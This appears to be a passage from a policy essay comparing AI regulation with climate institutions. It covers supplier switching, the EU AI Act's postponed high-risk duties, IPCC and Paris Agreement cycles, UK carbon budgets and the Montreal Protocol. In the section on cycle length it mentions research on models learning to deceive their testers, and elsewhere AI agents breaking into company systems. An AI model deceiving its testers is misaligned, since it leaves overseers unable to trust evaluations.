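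There is good evidence that many customers can leave. Menlo Ventures also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. Such a fall would be unlikely under strong lock-in, though it could have happened with few firms switching suppliers outright, because new customers may have chosen differently and existing ones may have divided their work among several suppliers. Suppliers have also made it easier to switch between their products. Many accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, and OpenAI has adopted Anthropic's standard for connecting models to other software. AI systems that write code can do some of the work of switching, which should reduce *K* further.

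Customers could also become dependent on these standards. Unruh notes that most of the US economy still uses its traditional weights and measures despite repeated official attempts to go metric. But being tied to a shared way of connecting software is a much milder problem than being tied to one company.

Short model lives make it easier for regulators to bring AI under new rules. If equipment lasts *L* years and its owners replace it at a steady rate, a rule that applies only to new equipment covers *t* ÷ *L* of the total after *t* years. After three years, a rule for new power plants with a 40-year life covers 7.5% of them, and a rule for new cars with a 15-year life covers 20%. A safety rule for new AI models could cover nearly all use of closed models within a year or so, although it would not reach open-weight copies already downloaded. A mistake in the design of a model is therefore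 much easier to correct than a mistake in the design of a power plant, but the same is not true of a decision to let one company run a ministry's correspondence.

### A government ordered to change supplier

In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies were to stop immediately, but those that depended on it more heavily, such as the Defense Department, had six months to do so.

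Some agencies moved quickly. Reuters reported within days that the State Department had switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model. The change was probably fairly simple, because the department had built the chatbot so that staff used the same program whichever model answered them. The switch is the best counterexample to the idea that a public body can't leave its AI supplier.

The Defense Department's six months suggest that replacing a model can take longer in harder cases. The military was using Anthropic's models on classified networks, where a replacement needs security approval as well as technical work. But six months was only the time the president allowed, and a federal judge blocked the order in late March, so the case doesn't establish how long a full replacement would have taken. Still, under the same order, the government expected some agencies to need days and others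 half a year.

Six months is short compared with the life of a power plant, but an agency that took that long to change AI supplier might find that the model it had chosen at the start was already out of date. An agency can shorten the process by keeping its own test questions, storing its data in a form that other suppliers' systems can read, and trying out a second supplier before it needs one. These steps cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, as spare capacity does on an electricity grid.

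### Gas plants for data centres

Carbon lock-in applies literally to one part of the AI industry. Data centres need a steady supply of electricity, and some developers and utilities are building gas plants to provide it.

In August 2025, Louisiana's utility regulator approved three gas plants, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, mainly to supply a Meta data centre. Seto and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that these plants commit the world to roughly 190 million tonnes of CO2, about as much as the coal plant in the earlier example. The figure could be higher if the data centre keeps the plants running day and night, or lower if the utility closes them early or captures the CO2.

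Meta's contract with the utility lasts 15 years, while gas plants commonly run for 30 or 40. By the end of the contract, Meta will have replaced its chips two or three times and its models many more times. If Meta then leaves, the utility will still own working plants that cost less to run than new ones would cost to build, and its other customers may have to pay for them.

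## Why climate policy is postponed and AI law arrives late

Governments could prevent much lock-in by acting before companies build anything, but in both fields they usually act later. Politicians put off climate policy because its costs come now and most of its benefits come after they have left office. Legislators are often late with AI because the technology changes while they are still drafting, though the history of the European Union's AI Act suggests that this explains only part of the delay.

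### Three obstacles to early action

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, calls climate change a "long problem", meaning one whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. In an interview, *Governing long problems* (Maertens, 2024), he gave three reasons why governments handle such problems badly.

Hale describes an early action paradox: governments have to act on a long problem before people feel its effects, when the danger is still uncertain and few voters care about it. These conditions help opponents of action. A review of Hale's book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that the costs of acting are known while the benefits are uncertain, and that oil companies have spent heavily to confuse the public debate.

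Hale uses "shadow interests" to mean the interests of people who don't exist yet. People harmed by a problem often drive political change, but future people can't vote, sue or protest. They depend on people alive today to guess what they would want.

Hale's last obstacle is institutional lag. Institutions must be hard to change to have any effect, but this makes them slow to adapt as the problem develops. The 1992 United Nations climate convention divided countries into industrialised ones and the rest, and Hale points out that governments have never updated the definition. South Korea is still outside the industrialised group, although it is now richer than several members. UN bodies were also slow to look beyond cutting emissions and help countries cope with the warming they already had.

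Even after a climate law passes, opponents may repeal it. *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* (2024) quotes a passage from Hale's book noting that opponents need to win only once, while supporters have to defend their gains permanently. Suppose that opponents have a 10% chance each year of gaining the power to repeal a climate law. The law then has a 73% chance of surviving for three years but only a 4% chance of surviving for 30. If legislators make repeal harder, so that the yearly chance falls to 2%, those figures rise to 94% and 55%. Protection against repeal is therefore much more valuable for a law that has to work for decades than for one that has to work for only a few years.

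### Promises that governments later break

Economists call a government's plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best to carry out when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977.

Suppose a government promises a carbon tax from 2030 so that cement companies will build cleaner plants now. A cleaner plant costs an extra $100 million and would save its owner $150 million in tax. Once the companies have built their plants, the government can please voters by dropping the tax and still have the cleaner plants. The companies know this, and building is profitable on average only if the tax has more than a two-in-three chance of surviving (100 ÷ 150). If they don't trust the government, they may not build cleaner plants, even if it intends to keep the tax.

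A recent reversal in the United States had a similar effect. In August 2022 Congress passed tax credits of up to $7,500 for people who bought new electric cars, available until the end of 2032. In July 2025 it ended them for cars bought after 30 September that year. This is not a pure case of time inconsistency, because control of Congress and the presidency had changed and the new majority had opposed the credits from the start. But any carmaker that had planned a factory around ten years of credits still lost the remaining years, and the next government to offer such credits will find it harder to persuade carmakers to rely on them.

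### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology law usually explain why law arrives late by the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The consultant Larry Downes popularised the idea in 2009. Scholars often mention it together with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, when people know little about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is difficult and expensive.

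A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma. Even if the EU had passed the AI Act in a single day in April 2021, its legislators would have known almost nothing about how people would use chatbots.

The dilemma once applied to climate as well. In 1895 a government could easily have steered carmakers away from the petrol engine, but the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius didn't publish his estimate of how much CO2 would warm the planet until the following year. Scientists were making usable projections of warming by the 1970s, so ignorance doesn't excuse the half century of delay in climate policy since then. Lawmakers who work on AI still face both halves of the dilemma, since they know little about the next models and people already depend on the current ones.

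### The AI Act, date by date

The AI Act's main rules apply to uses of AI that legislators consider "high-risk". These are uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

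The table sets the steps in the law beside events in AI. The leading models are those on the index kept by Epoch AI.

| Date | Step in the law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| November 2022 | Legislators are still negotiating | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4 lost the lead five months earlier |
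| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring apply | o1 leads |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | o3-pro leads, and GPT-5 overtakes it five days later |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus | Gemini 3 Pro took the lead the day before |
| July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force | GPT-5.5 Pro led at Epoch's last count, in June |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses (originally August 2026) | Unknown |
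| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products (originally August 2027) | Unknown |

At least nine models took the lead on Epoch's index after the Act's first bans took effect, raising the top score from 147 to 161 by June 2026. Four of them (GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro) took the lead while legislators were considering the Omnibus. If the lead keeps changing about every seven weeks, it will change ten more times before the duties for listed uses begin and about 15 times before those for products do.

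The law is less outdated than this count suggests. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants will have to manage the AI's risks and keep a person in charge, whichever model it uses.

The slow start helped in one respect. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. If the negotiations had finished by the summer of 2022, the Act would have lacked those rules, and the EU would have had to amend it soon after ChatGPT appeared.

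### What held up the high-risk rules

About 79 months separate the proposal from the start of the duties for listed uses. Legislators spent 39 of those months writing the Act and had always planned to give companies and authorities another 24 to prepare. The Omnibus added the remaining 16. The pacing problem is a fair description of the first 39 months but a much less convincing one of the last 16.

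The Omnibus's official reason for the postponement is that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, who said the delay would ensure that standards and guidelines were ready first and was "not about backing down from the rules". The EU and its members are themselves responsible for preparing the standards and setting up the authorities. AI's speed may have made the standards harder to write, but it can't explain why governments hadn't set up their authorities.

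The choice of which rules to delay is also evidence against speed as the cause. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models, the fastest-moving part of AI, took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Legislators postponed the rules for hiring, schools, medical devices and lifts, where change is slower. If lawmakers had been unable to keep up with the technology, they would more likely have postponed the rules for general-purpose models instead.

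Politics probably played a part. TRT World mentions media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules, and that Washington had also raised concerns. Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that legislators fast-tracked the measure because industry and member states worried that companies and regulators weren't ready. These explanations are hard to separate, because companies that aren't ready have good reason to lobby, and little reason to prepare if they expect the lobbying to succeed.

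Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for changing too little. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the mostly cosmetic changes only give Brussels more time. If she is right, the same complaints will return as December 2027 approaches.

The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, roughly a fifth of the time the original Act took. Legislators faced a deadline because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the ban on such "nudifier" apps was not in the Commission's text and that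 the European Parliament added it during negotiations. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission published its proposal.

The postponement will affect some systems for longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its supplier significantly changes the design, and so are further copies of the same type and model. Rapid progress in AI limits the damage, because suppliers who want to use better models will often have to redesign their systems. But the exemption gives suppliers a reason to keep selling an old design for as long as customers will buy it.

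### What a panel of experts expected

In the spring of 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked European specialists whether regulators could keep up (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people, and 29 answered, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, with 12 answering both.

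The researchers used a policy Delphi, a method that tries to map disagreements among experts. The experts answer questionnaires over several rounds without knowing who the other participants are. Most Delphi studies instead try to bring experts closer together by showing them the group's answers and letting them revise their own. The researchers changed most of the questions between rounds, so the figures are first answers, not revised after discussion.

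Of the 22, 18 thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The other four were neutral. They were more divided on whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would suit increasingly capable general-purpose systems. About a third of the 22 thought it would, about a quarter thought it wouldn't, and the rest were neutral.

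The panel was small, and only two of the first-round participants came from industry. Their answers also show what specialists expected, not what has happened since. Still, although the panel was generally sympathetic to regulation, nobody on it thought governments were likely to keep up.

One panelist disputed the old claim that regulation always lags behind technology, arguing that laws set out values that new technologies have to respect whenever they appear. The EU's data protection law, for example, dates from 2016, but Italy's data protection authority used it to block ChatGPT temporarily in March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release. Other panelists thought ChatGPT was hardly compatible with that law and complained that regulators had done too little and had been late to enforce it.

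Respondents to the second questionnaire rated ways to keep the AI Act effective as the technology changes. Money and staff for enforcement ranked highest, with more than four in five rating them important. Powers to update the Act without rewriting it came next. There was less support for defining AI without reference to particular technologies, an approach the EU usually emphasises. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before they have to comply fully, ranked last.

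Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's future depends more on political commitment than on clever drafting. They cite research by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo on EU telecommunications law, which survived major technological changes although legislators became less committed to applying it flexibly. The carbon tax has a similar problem, because the text of the promise matters less than whether later governments want to keep it.

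### Laws that took months

Some governments have regulated AI much faster than the EU. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The final rules took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy, with immediate effect.

California shows how politics can delay a law that legislators have already finished. In 2024 its legislature passed a safety bill for the largest AI models within a single session, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. The technology had changed considerably by then, but California would have had a law a year earlier if Newsom had signed the first bill.

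How late these laws were depends on the starting point. California's 2025 law passed and took effect in less than a year, but more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Much of the wait came before anyone introduced a bill, while legislators were deciding whether to act at all. The Collingridge dilemma and Hale's early action paradox are most likely to hold them back at that stage.

The quick laws, including the nudifier ban, are also narrower. Banning one practice or requiring a document to be published doesn't take new technical standards, whereas the EU tried to set detailed requirements for a dozen kinds of use at once. A legislature may therefore be unable to act both quickly and comprehensively, though a series of narrow laws could eventually cover much of what a comprehensive one would.

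### Firm commitments and rules that can change

These causes of delay need opposite remedies. A law should be hard to undo when later governments may give in to short-term pressure, but easy to revise when its rules may soon be out of date.

By the earlier arithmetic, making repeal harder greatly improves a law's chance of surviving for 30 years but helps much less over three. A rule that will be obsolete in three years therefore gains fairly little from this protection, and if the rule turns out to be bad, the protection makes it harder to remove.

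Legislators faced this choice in the Omnibus. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Council of member states and the Parliament both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the compromise to May. Fixed dates tell companies when to be ready and prevent a late standard from delaying the law again. But the duties can't begin earlier if the standards are finished ahead of time, and they will begin in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, unless legislators change the date.

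Hale thinks durability and flexibility are compatible. The Blavatnik School of Government, where he works, describes balancing them as one of the difficulties his book addresses. According to the Stanford review, he favours firm goals combined with constant updating. He suggests giving long-term goals to bodies partly protected from short-term pressure, as governments already do with central banks and courts. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and Finland and Kenya have parliamentary committees with a similar role. Hale says none of these tools is enough alone. The reviewer adds that such bodies would also defend their own interests and might resist change.

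For AI, legislators could make the regulator, its budget and the basic duty to manage risks hard to abolish, while leaving the tests and technical thresholds easy to change. This is sensible, but rules that are easy to update are also easy to weaken, and the Omnibus updated some rules and weakened others. It banned nudifier apps in response to a harm that had spread since legislators adopted the Act. It also relaxed a duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The main reason given was the burden on companies, especially small ones, rather than any change in the technology.

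One safeguard would be to let an agency tighten a rule quickly but require a legislative vote to loosen it. This would make it harder to weaken the law quietly, but it would also leave companies stuck with an agency's mistakes for longer, a real drawback when nobody understands the technology well.

### Short-termism in AI policy

AI policy also suffers from short-termism, though in a somewhat different way from climate policy. Hale's *Long Problems* is mainly about climate, but its publisher lists technology governance among the other long-term problems its argument covers. Many of AI's risks, however, are too near in time to count as long problems under Hale's definition. Shadow interests, meaning those of people not yet born, also matter less for AI, since Ojanen found that it creates a milder conflict between generations than climate change does.

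The early action paradox fits AI much better. Companies pay to comply with rules now, while the public benefits later and can't easily see the accidents the rules prevented. If a politician delays a rule by 16 months, the companies will probably thank them and few other people will react.

Ojanen and colleagues argue that elections set the pace of AI policy less than they do in other fields, because private companies hold so much of the power. When the heads of these companies say that machines with human-level intelligence are a few years away and that the first country to build them will win a decisive advantage, careful regulation looks like a way to lose a race. Their panel's answers are consistent with this. 86% wanted strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. Most were also undecided or thought it unlikely that governments would severely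 restrict the most capable models for safety reasons within a few years.

Postponement also weakens trust, as in the carbon tax example. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while a rival that waited gained 16 months. Both may now suspect the EU will postpone the rules again. If many companies wait for that reason, they will again be able to say truthfully that they aren't ready. Legal 500's note advises companies not to count on another extension.

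The causes of delay should become easier to distinguish as December 2027 approaches. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to have the standards and other support ready in good time. If they are late again, the EU's preparations will be at fault, though AI's speed may have made them harder. If legislators postpone the rules even though the standards and support are ready, short-term politics will be the more likely explanation.

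## Which climate institutions depend on slow change

The EU set dates for its AI rules years ahead and then had to move them. Most climate institutions also work to dates set years ahead, but this seldom causes trouble because warming is slow. Anyone who wants to copy such an institution for AI needs to know which parts depend on the climate changing little between those dates and which would work at any speed.

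### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Unpaid scientists write three reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, followed by a shorter synthesis. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) count more than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers in the cycle that ended in 2023. The reports totalled about 8,000 pages.

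Government delegates then go through each report's summary line by line. Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024) reports that they have sometimes deleted whole sections. The review takes time, but Buck and colleagues regard it as a core function of the IPCC. Governments that have agreed on the wording don't usually dispute it later in UN climate negotiations, so they can argue about what to do instead of whether the science is right.

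IPCC assessment cycles have settled at around seven years because of the amount of work involved, not because the rules require it. This is tolerable only because the evidence ages slowly. The cutoff for new papers in the last physical-science report was January 2021, and the next report can't appear before April 2028, so by then governments will be relying on evidence more than seven years old. At the present rate, human-caused warming increases by 0.19°C in seven years, and the explanation for it doesn't change.

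An AI assessment that stopped accepting evidence in January 2021 would have covered GPT-3 but missed ChatGPT, which was released 22 months later. Its outline might also have been out of date. Governments approved the outlines of the next climate reports in early 2025, three years before the first is due, and an AI report outlined then might well have had no chapter on AI agents breaking into companies' computer systems.

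### A test of cycle length

A simple ratio shows how far an institution depends on slow change:

ratio = length of the cycle ÷ time in which the governed quantity changes materially

If the ratio is below one, the last report is still roughly accurate when the next one arrives. If it is well above one, governments spend most of the cycle relying on an outdated report. The ratio depends on what counts as a material change, so the table shows it for a large and a small change in both warming and AI.

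| Quantity | Material change | Time it takes | Ratio for a seven-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 0.5°C, the gap between 1.5°C and 2°C | 18.5 years | 0.4 |
| Warming | 0.1°C | 3.7 years | 1.9 |
| Cost of solar power | Halving, at the pace of the 2010s | 3.3 years | 2.1 |
| AI capability | 20 points on Epoch AI's index, as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 1.4 years | 4.9 |
| AI capability | One doubling of METR's time horizon | 89 to 197 days | 13 to 29 |

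AI has the higher ratio whichever rows we compare, though the smallest gap (4.9 against 1.9) is less than threefold. AI's ratio would fall to one only if an assessment appeared about every 17 months, as measured by the index, or every three to six months, as measured by the time horizon. The test assumes that AI continues to progress at its recent pace. It also covers only quantities, so it doesn't apply to findings such as an explanation of how models learn to deceive their testers, which could remain correct through many generations of models.

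The IPCC's 2022 mitigation report found that the cost of solar power had fallen by 85% between 2010 and 2019. Chapters on clean technology can therefore be badly out of date before the next report replaces them, while the physics in the same assessment stays current for longer.

### The dispute over the next reports

At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time running to agree when to publish the next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In each of the six earlier cycles, they settled the timetable within two years, according to another Carbon Brief *Q&A*. The present cycle began in July 2023.

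*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that delegates were still considering. In all four, governments would approve the physical-science report in April or May 2028. The timetables differ on the other two reports, and the mitigation report would be finished in September 2028 on the fastest and July 2029 on the slowest.

India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time. They say researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish soon enough for the reports to include their work, and that some can't easily leave their jobs to do unpaid work for the IPCC. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that supporters of the faster timetable suspect oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief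 there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate.

The panel met again online in early December. It agreed a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026, so the delay makes full publication that year less likely.

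The fastest and slowest timetables are ten months apart. Human-caused warming increases by about 0.02°C in that time, so the physical science would hardly change. Governments care about the difference because a climate conference in November 2028 falls within those ten months. If the report were about AI, the same delay would be long enough for the time horizon to double 1.5 to 3.5 times, which would also change what the report had to describe.

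### Five-year pledges and the stocktake

The 2028 conference matters because it will conclude the second global stocktake, in which governments assess their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Countries renew their voluntary pledges every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Each stocktake ends two years before the next pledges are due, so that governments can take it into account. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 and informed the pledges for 2035, which were due in 2025.

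This design assumes that evidence stays useful for a long time. The physical-science report available in Dubai helped shape targets for 2035, 14 years after its evidence ended. This is reasonable for CO2, but an AI pledge made in the same way would have required someone in 2021 to know which capabilities would matter in 2035.

Five-year pledges can go out of date even in climate policy. China pledged to have at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and reached that total in 2024, so the pledge required nothing more for its last six years. The Paris Agreement lets a country strengthen its pledge at any time but doesn't require it to do so before the next round. AI pledges would go out of date this way much more often, so they would need a rule for what happens when a country meets one early.

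The stocktake's five-year cycle also fits poorly with the IPCC's seven-year cycle. If the two start together, they coincide again only after 35 years. An IPCC task group on the problem noted that evidence for the second stocktake should be ready by March or April 2027 (IPCC, 2020). None of the current timetables comes within a year of that date. Even the physical-science report would arrive only a month or two before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The third stocktake runs from 2031 to 2033, so the IPCC would have to produce its next set of reports within five years to be in time (Climate Analytics, 2024).

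Warming is slow enough that the stocktake can get by with older reports, although several governments would regard that as a serious loss. It would be a bigger problem for AI policy if reviews and the evidence for them were produced on different cycles. Governments could end up judging their progress against a risk assessment written before the systems in question existed.

The Paris system has bigger weaknesses than its speed, however. Countries face no automatic penalty for missing their targets, which bianet's opinion piece *Holding climate science hostage* (2026) criticizes. The piece also cites a UN estimate that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century even if countries fully met their current pledges. Shorter pledge rounds would let governments revise weak pledges more often, but wouldn't make them promise more.

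### Britain's carbon budgets

A UK carbon budget is a legal cap on the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government must set each one by 30 June in the twelfth year before it begins. In June 2021 it set the sixth budget, which allows 965 million tonnes from 2033 to 2037. The seventh, for 2038 to 2042, was due by June 2026.

The Act deliberately gives twelve years' notice of each budget because power plants last for decades, and a company deciding whether to build a gas plant wants to know what the law will allow midway through the plant's life. Setting a budget this early is safe because a tonne of CO2 will have about the same effect on the climate when the budget begins. The Act allows a government to change a budget it has already set only if circumstances have changed significantly.

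An equivalent AI rule for 2026 would date from 2014, three years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Legislators in 2014 couldn't have chosen a sensible measure of AI, let alone a limit. Advance notice could still help with the slow parts of AI deployment, such as data centres and their power supply.

Britain has also had a small version of this problem with carbon. In 2019 Parliament tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero, through an order of less than two pages rather than a new Act. But the government had already set the carbon budgets for 2023 to 2032 to suit the 80% target, and it left them unchanged. Because the target changed within the notice period, the legal caps for those years were looser than the new goal implied.

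The Act also has a faster part. The independent Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government has to reply. Ministers can therefore learn within a year that their policies are failing, even though the limit stays fixed.

### Net-zero dates

Britain and the EU aim for net zero by 2050, China before 2060 and India by 2070. These targets are single dates with no repeating cycle, but they depend heavily on the goal staying the same. That assumption is sound for CO2, because the warming it causes roughly stops when the world reaches net zero, whenever that happens.

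A target date for reaching zero emissions doesn't limit how much people emit before then. If the world cut its CO2 emissions in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year in 2026 to zero in 2050, it would emit about 500 billion tonnes. If it kept emitting at the 2026 rate until 2045 and then cut to zero in five years, it would emit about 900 billion tonnes, causing roughly 0.18°C more warming. Governments therefore need intermediate targets. The EU's newest, which became law in 2026, is a 90% cut from 1990 levels by 2040, as Excélsior's *Top 7* reports.

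AI has no counterpart to net zero. Researchers haven't identified a level of capability at which the danger stops growing, and such a level would probably change as defences improved. Slower progress wouldn't create a fixed level either, so a net-zero date is a poor model for AI at any speed of progress.

### Parts that work at any speed

Emissions reporting depends much less on slow change. Every April, industrialised countries have to submit an inventory of their emissions to the UN, covering every year from 1990 to the year before last. This requires no predictions, so the same procedure would work if emissions suddenly doubled or halved. The countries use common methods, which the IPCC updates separately, so a change in method doesn't require a new treaty.

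The delay in emissions inventories would be a problem for AI. An inventory submitted in April 2026 covers emissions up to the end of 2024, and most of the AI models that led the field in 2024 are of little interest by 2026. California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers also relies on reporting, but it generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. This kind of reporting works best for incidents, since there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

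Standing secretariats don't depend on slow change either. The IPCC has too few permanent staff to avoid delays between cycles. Its secretariat in Geneva is small, governments elect new scientific leaders for each cycle, and the technical teams that manage the reports have to form again. In the last cycle, governments held the election in October 2015, and production of the main assessment began only in mid-2016. The task group asked governments and observers to score seven ways of reorganising the IPCC's work against 35 criteria. Only earlier elections scored above zero under all seven.

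After the annual climate conference, COP31, ended in November 2026 without an overall agreement, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, also called for more continuity. He proposed that successive conference presidencies follow a common strategy and that the secretariat work with governments all year round, according to Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy*. A year-round staff would be even more useful for AI, since three or four models could take the lead in turn during a six-month gap between teams.

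### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of an international agreement that can change quickly. It limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and its rules can be changed far faster than the ozone layer can recover. CFCs stay in the air for decades or longer, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

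Governments can alter the treaty in two ways. An amendment adds new chemicals and binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and it binds every member without ratification. The steps for an adjustment are as follows:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before a meeting, and the members meet every year.
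2. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
3. The new limits take effect six months after the UN formally notifies the members, unless the decision specifies another date.

Governments used this procedure within three years of signing the 1987 text, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In June 1990, the members agreed in London to end the use of CFCs by 2000. In November 1992, in Copenhagen, they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries generally had until 2010, and there were exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

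| Decision | Kind of change | Agreed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End CFC use by 2000 | Adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 months |
| Add carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals | Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 months |
| End CFC use by 1996 | Adjustment | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 months |
| Add HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs | Amendment | November 1992 | June 1994 | 19 months |
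| End HCFC use sooner | Adjustment | September 2007 | May 2008 | 8 months |
| Add HFCs, a later substitute | Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 months |

An adjustment takes about 14 to 16 months from proposal to legal force, including the six months' notice. Countries can start planning once they agree to it.

The scientists worked at a similar pace. The treaty requires a review of the evidence at least every four years, but they reported in 1989 and again in 1991, in time for the London and Copenhagen meetings. Governments don't approve these reports line by line, but they still acted on them, probably because the ozone hole was alarming, only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available.

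An AI treaty could copy the adjustment procedure, which would suit AI much better than renegotiating a treaty each time but would still be slow compared with AI progress. In 14 months, the time horizon doubles two to five times and the leading model changes about nine times. The procedure would therefore work for general duties, such as how soon developers must report an incident, but not for limits on particular models.

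The Montreal Protocol's quick route for tightening limits also works only for chemicals already on its list. Each has an ozone depletion potential, which compares the damage a kilogram of it does with that done by a kilogram of a standard CFC. Members can tighten a limit quickly because they already agree on what they are limiting. Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which takes about two years to come into force. In AI, the new danger may often be a kind of capability that nobody listed, so an AI treaty might need the slow route more often than the Montreal Protocol does. Letting a technical body extend the list could reduce this problem, but governments would have to trust that body a great deal.

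### How often AI's own bodies report

AI already has several international bodies, and some of them work much faster than their climate counterparts.

| Body | Dates | Interval | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Interim report May 2024, full reports January 2025 and February 2026, updates October and November 2025 | About a year, with shorter updates | Nominate advisers, but don't approve the text |
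| UN scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025, members appointed February 2026 | A year | Appoint the 40 members |
| AI summits | November 2023, May 2024, February 2025, February 2026 | Six, nine and then 12 months | Negotiate a joint statement |

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by Bengio and colleagues, came out of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. The organisers added shorter updates because they thought a yearly report couldn't keep pace with AI. By the same test, a yearly cycle has a ratio of 0.7 using the index and between 1.9 and 4.1 using the time horizon. The IPCC's ratios are 0.4 and 1.9 against warming. A yearly AI report is therefore not much worse suited to its subject than a seven-year climate report, and the updates narrow the gap.

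The UN panel took longer to start. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, but it had no members for 17 months. That is still quick for the UN. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and almost two more years to publish its first report, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website. Chatham House, a British policy institute, thinks that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that its search for consensus can weaken what it produces.

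AI summits have become less frequent while AI progress has sped up. The first two were six months apart, and the latest two were a year apart. More frequent summits might not achieve much, since the climate conference meets every year and still ended without an overall agreement in 2026. But they would give governments and companies more frequent deadlines for publishing what they have promised.

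### What faster cycles cost

When the IPCC's task group considered a five-year cycle, critics predicted lower quality, more errors and more work for everyone. Supporters replied that authors would burn out less and have fewer new papers to read for each report. If researchers published at a steady rate, a five-year report would have about 70% as many new papers to cover as a seven-year one. In the scoring, the two five-year options received the most low marks, especially for workload and organisation, but one of them scored among the best for relevance and timeliness.

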